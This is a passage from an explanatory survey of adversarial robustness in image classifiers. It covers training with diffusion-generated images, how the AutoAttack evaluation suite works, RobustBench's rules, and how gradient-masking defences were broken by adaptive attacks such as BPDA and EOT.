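FID is a standard measure of how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, and lower is better. Even the set with the worst FID, 35.54, gave higher robust accuracy than training without generated images. The gains in the table cannot be added together, because the experiments start from different settings.

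A comparison on the larger WideResNet-70-16 also suggests that image quality matters. The best previous WideResNet-70-16 without outside data had trained on 100 million images from an older diffusion model and scored 66.11 percent. Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million images from EDM, with the same number of epochs and the same batch size, and scored 4.6 points higher. Part of this gain may come from better labels, because the older model did not generate images by class and a classifier labeled them afterwards. When Wang and colleagues generated and labeled EDM images the same way for the smaller network, robust accuracy fell from 63.35 to 62.45 percent.

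Longer training helps only if there is enough data. Without generated images, robust accuracy in a 400-epoch run peaked at 54.57 percent after 86 epochs and fell to 44.89 percent by the end, a decline called robust overfitting. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy ended close to its peak, and longer runs did better, although going from 1,600 to 2,400 epochs added only 0.2 points.

Increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 50 million added just 1.2 points in runs of 400 epochs. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the network's limited capacity. Another reason is that such a run processes only 20 million images, 14 million of them generated, so most of the 50 million were never used.

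Wang and colleagues tried five common ways of altering training images, such as blanking out a patch or pasting in part of another image, and none did better under AutoAttack than simple cropping and flipping.

### Real and generated images in the mix

Wu and colleagues tested what share of the training data should be generated. They trained a ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs at each of ten mixing ratios, using a pool of 50 million generated images. To save computation, they measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD, although their table labels the column "AA", the usual abbreviation for AutoAttack.

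| Share of generated images (%) | Natural accuracy (%) | PGD-40 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 10 | 88.89 | 62.63 |
| 20 | 91.28 | 66.73 |
| 50 | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 80 | 94.17 | 73.52 |
| 90 | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100 | 94.41 | 73.56 |

These figures are not comparable with AutoAttack results. With an 80 percent share and twice as many epochs, the same architecture scores 71.31 percent under AutoAttack, more than two points below the PGD-40 figure in the table.

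The 16.9-point rise from using no generated images to using 90 percent probably overstates their benefit. Wu and colleagues always tested the network from the end of training, and by then a network trained only on real images had seen each photograph 1,000 times. In the WideResNet experiments without generated images, PGD-40 accuracy was about 9 points higher at its best than at the end. Stopping early would probably have helped the ViT-B/2 as well.

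At the other end of the table, removing the last 10 percent of real images lowered PGD-40 accuracy by only 0.21 points, or 21 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a WideResNet entirely on generated images, using each image once, and it reached 71.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. The classifier hardly needs the real photographs once a diffusion model has been trained on them, probably because the diffusion model can generate nearly endless variations of the 50,000 photographs, which the classifier cannot memorise.

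### Architecture and training length

In the name WideResNet-70-16, 70 is the number of layers and 16 is a multiplier for their width. ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2 are the "base" and "large" sizes of the vision transformer, with patches of 2 × 2 pixels. The table gives each network's number of parameters (adjustable weights) and the number of images it processed in training, counting repeats. Results are percentages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

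| Network | Parameters (millions) | Images processed (millions) | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 120 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 100 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 | about 340 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 | 500 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 100 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2, longer training | 85 | 300 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
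| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 100 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2, longer training | 302 | 500 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

Wang and colleagues trained the first two networks, Bartoldson and colleagues trained the WideResNet-82-8 and WideResNet-94-16, and Wu and colleagues trained the transformers. Two values are approximate. The size of the WideResNet-94-16 is estimated from the sizes of shallower networks of the same width, and the image count for the WideResNet-82-8 is estimated from its computing budget, which is the same as that of the WideResNet-70-16.

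The WideResNet-70-16 and the shorter transformer runs used the same 50 million generated images and the same number of epochs. The ViT-B/2 scored 0.62 points higher under AutoAttack, with a third of the parameters and 56 percent of the computation per image. Some of that lead came from tuning. With the WideResNet's values of β and label smoothing, the ViT-B/2 scored 71.07 percent, a lead of only 0.38 points, and its natural accuracy was 0.22 points lower than the WideResNet's.

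The models also used different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. The transformers used Lion, while the WideResNets used stochastic gradient descent. Lion is essential for the ViT-B/2, whose natural accuracy was only 75.06 percent without it. But it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by only 0.11 points, so it probably does not explain the transformers' lead.

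The best ViT-L/2 is 4.28 points ahead of the WideResNet-70-16. Changing the network and its settings accounts for 1.48 of those points, and training the new network five times as long accounts for the other 2.80.

Comparing the ViT-L/2 with the WideResNet-94-16 gives a similar estimate of what the architecture adds. After each network has processed 500 million images, the ViT-L/2 leads by 1.26 points. The WideResNet had more parameters and trained on better, more varied generated images, so the transformer's advantage might be larger if both used the same data. Wu and colleagues expect their transformer to improve with those images but had no access to them.

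Extra parameters are of limited use without longer training. The WideResNet-82-8 beat the older WideResNet-70-16 by 0.9 points with the same amount of compute and less than a third of the parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues had used scaling laws, which are formulas that relate loss to network size and data, to predict that the older network was too large for its amount of training.

Wu and colleagues also compared heat maps of the image regions that most influence each network. They found that the transformer used the whole object, while the WideResNet used mainly the centre of the image. They took this as a sign that the transformer had learned what the objects are. A few selected images are weak evidence for that, and the maps do not show that this difference makes the transformer more robust.

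### Diffusion representation alignment

To remove noise from a picture, the diffusion model has to compute internal features that describe what the picture contains. Huang and colleagues' method, diffusion representation alignment, trains the classifier to compute similar features, even when its input is under attack.

During each training step, the diffusion model receives the unattacked image with a little noise added, and its internal activations serve as the target. Its weights do not change. The classifier receives the attacked image, and a small auxiliary network translates the classifier's features into a form that can be compared with the target. The loss gains one term:

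total loss = TRADES loss − 1.2 · cos( translated classifier features, diffusion features )

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the loss falls as the two sets align. Training takes about 4 percent longer on CIFAR and 13 percent longer on ImageNet. The diffusion model and the auxiliary network are used only during training, so classifying an image takes the same amount of computation as before.

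The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the extra term, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 → 92.32 | 63.35 → 64.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 → 93.17 | 67.31 → 67.86 |
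| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34 → 69.85 | 35.72 → 36.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53 → 69.95 | 36.52 → 37.43 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91 → 74.53 | 49.40 → 51.77 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 → 76.30 | 54.34 → 56.42 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 → 76.86 | 54.88 → 55.53 |

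Alignment raised both natural and robust accuracy in every case. Its robust gains on CIFAR-10 were modest, though, and smaller in the runs with generated images than in the run without. On ImageNet, adding 4 million generated images raised the ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy by 4.9 points, about twice as much as alignment alone did. For the WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million images, a rival change to the loss called IKL reached 67.75 percent robust accuracy, almost the same as alignment, but its natural accuracy was one point lower.

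The benefit seems to depend on features from a model that generates images. Huang and colleagues instead tried features from an ordinary classifier, trained on noisy images with the same type of network as the diffusion model's encoder. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62 percent, below the 63.35 percent without any alignment. On ImageNet, they tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, three widely used image models that do not learn by removing noise, and training collapsed within a few epochs each time. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator that they did not adapt to CIFAR-10, added only about 0.25 points.

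## How does the standard white-box attack work?

Most of the robust accuracies quoted so far come from AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it because results from plain PGD depended heavily on the settings each research team chose. With poor settings, PGD misses adversarial examples, and the defence looks more robust than it is.

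### Where plain PGD goes wrong

PGD users must choose a step size, and no single value suits every network. Croce and Hein compared several on the same networks, using 100 steps and five restarts each time. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, steps of ε/4 reduced accuracy to 44.83 percent, while steps of 2ε were too coarse and reduced it only to 46.46 percent. On a network from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), ε/4 reduced accuracy to 13.79 percent and 2ε to 4.39 percent, so relying on ε/4 would have overstated that network's accuracy at least threefold.

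Stopping the attack too early also inflates measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of AutoAttack's 100, left out one of the four attacks, and reported accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. This difference is larger than the 0.12 points between the two best ImageNet models listed there. But extra steps don't fix a bad step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps.

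A subtler problem is the cross-entropy loss. A classifier first computes a score zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ. The gradient that PGD follows is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where y is the correct class. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and so the whole gradient is close to 0. A small gradient would do no harm in itself, because the ℓ∞ attack uses only its sign. But networks usually run in single precision, which rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, and zero has no sign to follow.

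Suppose network B computes exactly the same logits as network A, multiplied by 100. For a picture of a cat, they might give these values:

| | Cat (correct) | Dog | Deer | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, network A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities, network A | 0.831 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Weights in the gradient, network A | −0.169 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Logits, network B | 400 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
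| Probabilities, network B | 1 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻¹³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| Weights in the gradient, network B, after rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give every image the same label, so they have the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy. PGD can attack network A, but it doesn't move from its starting point on network B.

A published CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) has a natural accuracy of 81.30 percent. PGD on the cross-entropy loss only reduced this to 78.94 percent with every step size that Croce and Hein tried. Nearly all of the gradient values were zero. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, the gradients stopped vanishing and PGD began to succeed. Under AutoAttack, the network's robust accuracy is 40.22 percent.

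### The four attacks

AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks that search differently. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) counted how many forward or backward passes through the network each attack needs for an image that resists all four.

| Attack | What it searches for | Search per image | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Any wrong label | 100 steps | 200 |
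| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | Nine chosen wrong labels, one at a time | 9 × 100 steps | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that gives each of nine wrong labels | 9 × 100 steps | 2,727 |
| Square | Any wrong label, without gradients | 5,000 random trials | 5,000 |

**APGD** (Auto-PGD) is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move, and each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one as momentum. In a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

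- Fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

At the first review, for instance, the attack halves the step size if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. It then returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. The early steps therefore explore the allowed region widely, and the later ones refine the best candidate.

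**The DLR loss** (difference of logits ratio) solves the problem of scale:

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

Here z_π1 is the highest logit and z_π3 the third highest. The loss is negative when the network classifies the image correctly and positive when it misclassifies it. For the cat picture, network A gives −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = −0.67, and network B gives −(400 − 200)/(400 − 100) = −0.67. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the constant cancels. Both networks therefore have the same DLR loss on every image, and the same gradient with respect to the image.

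AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one particular wrong class t:

DLR_t = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 )

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-highest logit. With "deer" as the target, the loss with the original denominator would be −(4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = −1, and it would stay at −1 however the logits changed, as long as their ranking stayed the same. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein found that these nine runs reduced accuracy further than five untargeted runs in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12.5 points.

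The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, average accuracy under attack with the cross-entropy loss was 54.84 percent for the most successful fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00 percent for untargeted APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53 percent.

**FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the smallest change that produces the target label, rather than maximising a loss within the budget. The attack succeeds if that change is within the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat, moves the image to that boundary, and pulls it back towards the original.

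**Square** needs only the network's outputs, so useless gradients do not hinder it. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if it improves the attack's loss, and repeats this with gradually smaller squares.

### How the attacks combine

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on that image. To save time, it runs each attack only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. The table shows this process for ten imaginary images, numbered 1 to 10.

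| Stage | Images it would break if run on all ten | Accuracy under this attack alone | Images still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1, already mislabelled | 90% | 2–10 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 5–10 |
| Targeted APGD | 2, 3, 5 | 60% | 6–10 |
| Targeted FAB | 3, 4, 5 | 60% | 6–10 |
| Square | 2, 6 | 70% | 7–10 |

The robust accuracy is 40 percent, although no single attack brings it below 60 percent.

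On real networks, the combination of attacks matters most when a defence disables one kind of attack. The next table adds two such networks to three that have already appeared. One is the version without adversarial training from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), and the other is from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020). The values are Croce and Hein's robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent. The perturbation limit is 8/255, except for *Controlling Neural Level Sets* and *k-Winners-Take-All*, where it is about 7.9/255.

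| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| *Unlabeled Data* | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| *Controlling Neural Level Sets* | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| *Rethinking Softmax* | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| *k-Winners-Take-All* | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

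Targeted APGD is the most dependable of the four attacks. On the deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. The largest shortfall was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy.

For adversarially trained networks, most of AutoAttack's computation adds almost nothing. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) added its component attacks one at a time, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained with diffusion-generated images, APGD on cross-entropy broke 28.6 percent of the images, and targeted APGD raised this to 32.2 percent. FAB and Square broke no more, but they raised the average number of passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. On a network whose defence hides its gradients, Square raised the share of broken images from 75.6 to 86.5 percent. Melis and colleagues doubt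 that FAB and Square are worth the extra computation on ordinary robust networks. But an evaluator doesn't know in advance whether a new defence is ordinary, and running Square to find out takes less work than designing a new attack.

### What re-testing showed in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, including some for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for 8 of those. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, so small differences may partly reflect the choice of images.

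The ranking of the defences also changed. The two highest accuracies these papers had reported for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 68.7 and 66.9 percent to 36.45 and 26.93 percent, well below the 44.04 percent of the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained in 2017. Networks trained with plain adversarial training lost less accuracy. That of Mądry and colleagues and that of *Unlabeled Data* each fell 3.0 points from their reported accuracy.

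Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences. They averaged the gradients over 20 draws in three tests, but not in the other six, because randomness had little influence on those networks. All nine accuracies were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

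### RobustBench's rules and warnings

RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test and restricts entries to classifiers on which the test is likely to work. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- **Usable gradients.** A defence that rounds its input, for example, gives the same output when a pixel changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker then has to use random search, which is usually weaker, or design a substitute gradient for that particular defence.
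- **No randomness.** If the same image can receive different labels on different runs, robust accuracy needs a different definition, and the gradients become noisy.
- **No optimisation loop at test time.** Some defences solve an optimisation problem for each image before they label it. Computing a gradient through that process is difficult or very expensive.

These rules may exclude a defence that works. Croce and colleagues accept this because they value reliable figures over an open list, and they intend to relax the rules if a dependable standard test appears for the excluded types. They also require a public paper and the network's weights, so that they can run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a network without its weights, but mark the result as unverified.

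AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that meets all three conditions. One sign of this is that an attack without gradients succeeds where attacks with gradients fail, since gradients should make the search easier. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have finished. The rule comes from the *k-Winners-Take-All* network in the table above, on which Square removed more than 10 points. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square 30 times instead of running it once, the accuracy fell further, from 18.50 to 7.40 percent.

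AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks for unsuitable defences in September 2021, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of April 2026, RobustBench flags two of the 99 entries as potentially unreliable, and further attacks have lowered the accuracy of both by at least 7 points. The flag is "unknown" for about a third of the entries, mostly older ones. The accuracy of an unflagged network can also be overestimated. MeanSparse has no flag, but a better attack lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points. The leaderboard includes a column for best known accuracy to cover such cases.

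### How much stronger attacks add

For plain adversarially trained networks, that column hardly differs from the AutoAttack result. Eleven CIFAR-10 entries have a lower figure from MultiTargeted, another attack that aims at particular wrong classes. The differences are 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or 1 to 13 of the 10,000 test images.

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet leave more room for improvement, because AutoAttack tries only nine of the 99 or 999 wrong classes. It picks those with the highest logits, but the class with the highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. Melamed and colleagues' attack, MALT, chooses its targets by the ratio

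( z_y − z_t ) / ‖ ∇z_y − ∇z_t ‖

The numerator is the logit gap the attacker must close, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes as the image moves in the best direction. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 2 below that of the correct class and the gap shrinks by 1 per unit of change, while the logit for "truck" is 6 below and the gap shrinks by 6 per unit. "Dog" has the higher logit but needs a change of 2, whereas "truck" needs only 1. For a linear classifier, the class with the smallest ratio is exactly the nearest wrong class. Deep networks are only roughly linear over these distances, so for them the smallest ratio gives an estimate.

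MALT computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs targeted APGD on the nine with the best ratios. In two ImageNet examples, it succeeded with the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, which AutoAttack had not targeted. It also broke every image that AutoAttack broke, with 1,900 passes instead of 9,727.

Even so, the accuracies barely moved. The table gives them in percent, using RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and Melamed and colleagues for the rest.

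| Dataset | Network | AutoAttack | Lowest | Attack that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 66.58 | 66.56 | MultiTargeted |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18, 2021 | 58.63 | 58.50 | MultiTargeted |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 42.67 | 42.66 | MALT |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | 36.88 | 36.81 | MALT |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L, 2023 | 58.88 | 58.82 | MALT |

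When Melamed and colleagues computed the ratio for all 1,000 ImageNet target classes instead of 100, the accuracy of the network they tested stayed the same.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) changed the loss in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They maximised the probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the correct class. Their attack did better than other single attacks on 29 of the top RobustBench networks. The gradient of this loss, like that of cross-entropy, would round to zero on network B. The loss probably works on the RobustBench leaders because, as Croce and colleagues found, most networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks are underconfident, so their probabilities seldom come close to 1.

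These results make it unlikely that AutoAttack greatly overstates the accuracy of plain adversarially trained networks. If it regularly missed adversarial examples that a gradient search could reach, a better choice of targets should have found many more. A difference of a full percentage point between two such networks is therefore probably real, at least for the attacks known today.

Agreement between attacks still does not prove that a network is robust. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that AutoAttack cannot measure how far its result is from the worst case, so a high accuracy can mean a strong defence or a weak attack. They assembled sets of attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest successful change, and tested them on 13 networks not used to choose the attacks. Judged over a range of budgets, their sets matched or beat AutoAttack on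 10 of the 13 networks in ℓ∞ and on 12 in ℓ2. AutoAttack was stronger on the other three in ℓ∞, so neither method always finds the strongest attack. They measure each attack against the best result from their whole pool, which may itself fall short of the true worst case.

MultiTargeted, MALT and most of AutoAttack all follow gradients from a point near the original image, so they could all miss an adversarial example that no gradient leads to. Only a mathematical proof can rule that out. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has such a proof. Its robust accuracy is 32.64 percent under AutoAttack, slightly above the proven 32.24 percent. But the network is small and was trained to make proofs possible, and its natural accuracy is only 44.73 percent, so its result is weak evidence about the leading networks.

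Accuracy measured with AutoAttack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. The best models are therefore below 80 percent however good AutoAttack is, but the gap may be larger than measured.

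## Why have higher reported figures collapsed under better attacks?

Two defences have had higher reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any plain adversarially trained network. MeanSparse scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, and *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported 78 percent for its defence. Other researchers then designed attacks specifically for these defences, which lowered MeanSparse to 73.10 percent and a publicly available version of the other defence from 62 to 11 percent. AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of both because it relies mainly on gradients, which the defences had made less useful.

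### Gradient masking and its remedies

A defence masks its gradients if they no longer lead an attacker to adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this and how an attacker can get around each.

Gradients "shatter" when a step of the classifier has no derivative, or a derivative that is zero or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Both 0.43 and 0.431 become 0.4, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise 0.43 by 0.031, to 0.461, which rounds to 0.5.

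The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass. On the backward pass, which combines the derivatives of all the steps, it replaces the troublesome step g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If g changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, so

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

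In the rounding example, the attacker works out how the score would change if the rounded value rose, and moves the original value accordingly. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 31 percent of them are close enough to a rounding threshold to cross it, and each of those jumps by 0.1. The average shift is therefore 0.031, the same as without the defence.

Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD. Athalye and colleagues also found that the defense's real step usually has to stay in the forward pass. When they used the stand-in on both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

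Random gradients occur when a defence alters the image or the network differently each time it runs. A direction that raises the loss on one run may lower it on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n random draws t₁ to tₙ of the defence's transformation:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. One draw then has the correct sign 58 percent of the time, the average of 20 draws 81 percent, and the average of 100 draws 98 percent.

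Gradients vanish or explode when a defence repeats a computation many times before it classifies an image, because the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the repetitions. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷. The attacker can avoid the problem by searching over a different variable z and setting x = h(z), where h produces only images that the repeated computation leaves unchanged. The gradient calculation can then skip the loop. Applying BPDA to the whole loop also works in some cases.

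### The 2018 survey

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose white-box robustness had been claimed but not proved. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, had apparently already reached 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of about 8/255. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, using an attack they had designed for these discrete values. BPDA, which replaced each sudden step from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp, lowered the accuracy from 80 to 30 percent. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50 percent, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

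The table gives accuracies in percent for thermometer encoding and three other defences. Input transformations compress the image or rebuild it from pieces of unaltered images. Random resizing changes the image's size and adds a border. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
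| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

The original evaluations often used attacks that were too weak for the defence. Random resizing was tested with an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and a broader attack was dismissed as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) needed only a sample of the patterns at each step. Another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had been tested with only a single gradient step. Its accuracy fell to zero against an attack that took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each one.

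Some of the published results already contained signs that the attacks were too weak. Thermometer encoding had 80 percent accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67 percent against adversarial examples computed on a different network. Such transferred examples should be less effective than a white-box attack, so the white-box attack must have been missing adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of this kind, and later papers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not identify every case of gradient masking.

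The two defences without obfuscated gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the reported figure.

### The 2020 survey

In 2017 almost no developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defence. By 2020 nearly all of them did. To check whether this had made reported results reliable, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked 13 defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of strategies. They substantially lowered the reported performance of all 13, and most were no better than a baseline network.

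Existing techniques such as BPDA and EOT were enough to bring down the reported figures. The developers had often tested their defences with an attack that had worked on an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues drew six lessons from their attacks, and most of the defences illustrate more than one.

| Lesson | Defences that illustrate it, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, or something close to it | 7 |
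| Find the components that matter most and target those | 6 |
| Choose an objective that makes the attack simpler | 6 |
| Make sure that a higher loss really means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Try other search methods and settings, including attacks without gradients | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack during adversarial training | 3 |

The *k-Winners-Take-All* defence deliberately masks its gradients by keeping only the k largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps, and the gradient at a point is valid only in a very small region around it. The developers reported 50.0 percent accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

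Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the developers' evaluation, but it still found adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. After 100 of these steps, accuracy was 0.16 percent. This averaging works much like EOT, except that the attacker adds the randomness because the defence has none.

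Averaging does not help if the attack has the wrong objective. One defence, *The Odds are Odd*, adds noise to each image and rejects the image if the logits change suspiciously. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4 percent of attacks on CIFAR-10, and they had tested it with EOT. But PGD raises the network's confidence in the wrong label as far as it can, and the defence could detect this excess confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence then detected at most 17 percent of the attacks, and none once they added EOT to the new objective.

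One randomised classifier mislabelled unaltered images 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong. Another defence applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs. This equals y mathematically, but computing it made the gradients unstable. Removing this step from the attack's calculation broke the defence.

Several developers had relied on transferred adversarial examples to check for masking. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50 percent. Transferred examples could expose a problem in thermometer encoding partly because its reported robust accuracy was so high, at 80 percent.

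### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is a small addition to a network that has already had adversarial training. For each channel of features inside the network, it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values found on training images. It then replaces every value a that lies close to the mean:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α·σ, and a otherwise

The constant α sets the width of the band around the mean. The idea is that values near the mean carry little information about the object, but an attacker can use small shifts in thousands of them. Replacing every value in the band with the mean should remove those shifts while barely affecting natural accuracy.

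Suppose μ is 1.0 and the band runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Inputs of 1.06 and 1.09 both give an output of 1.0, so the derivative is zero, and a gradient attack treats this feature as irrelevant. But if the attacker pushes the input to 1.11, the output jumps from 1.0 to 1.11. Features outside the band still have normal gradients, so the attacker loses only part of the information it needs.

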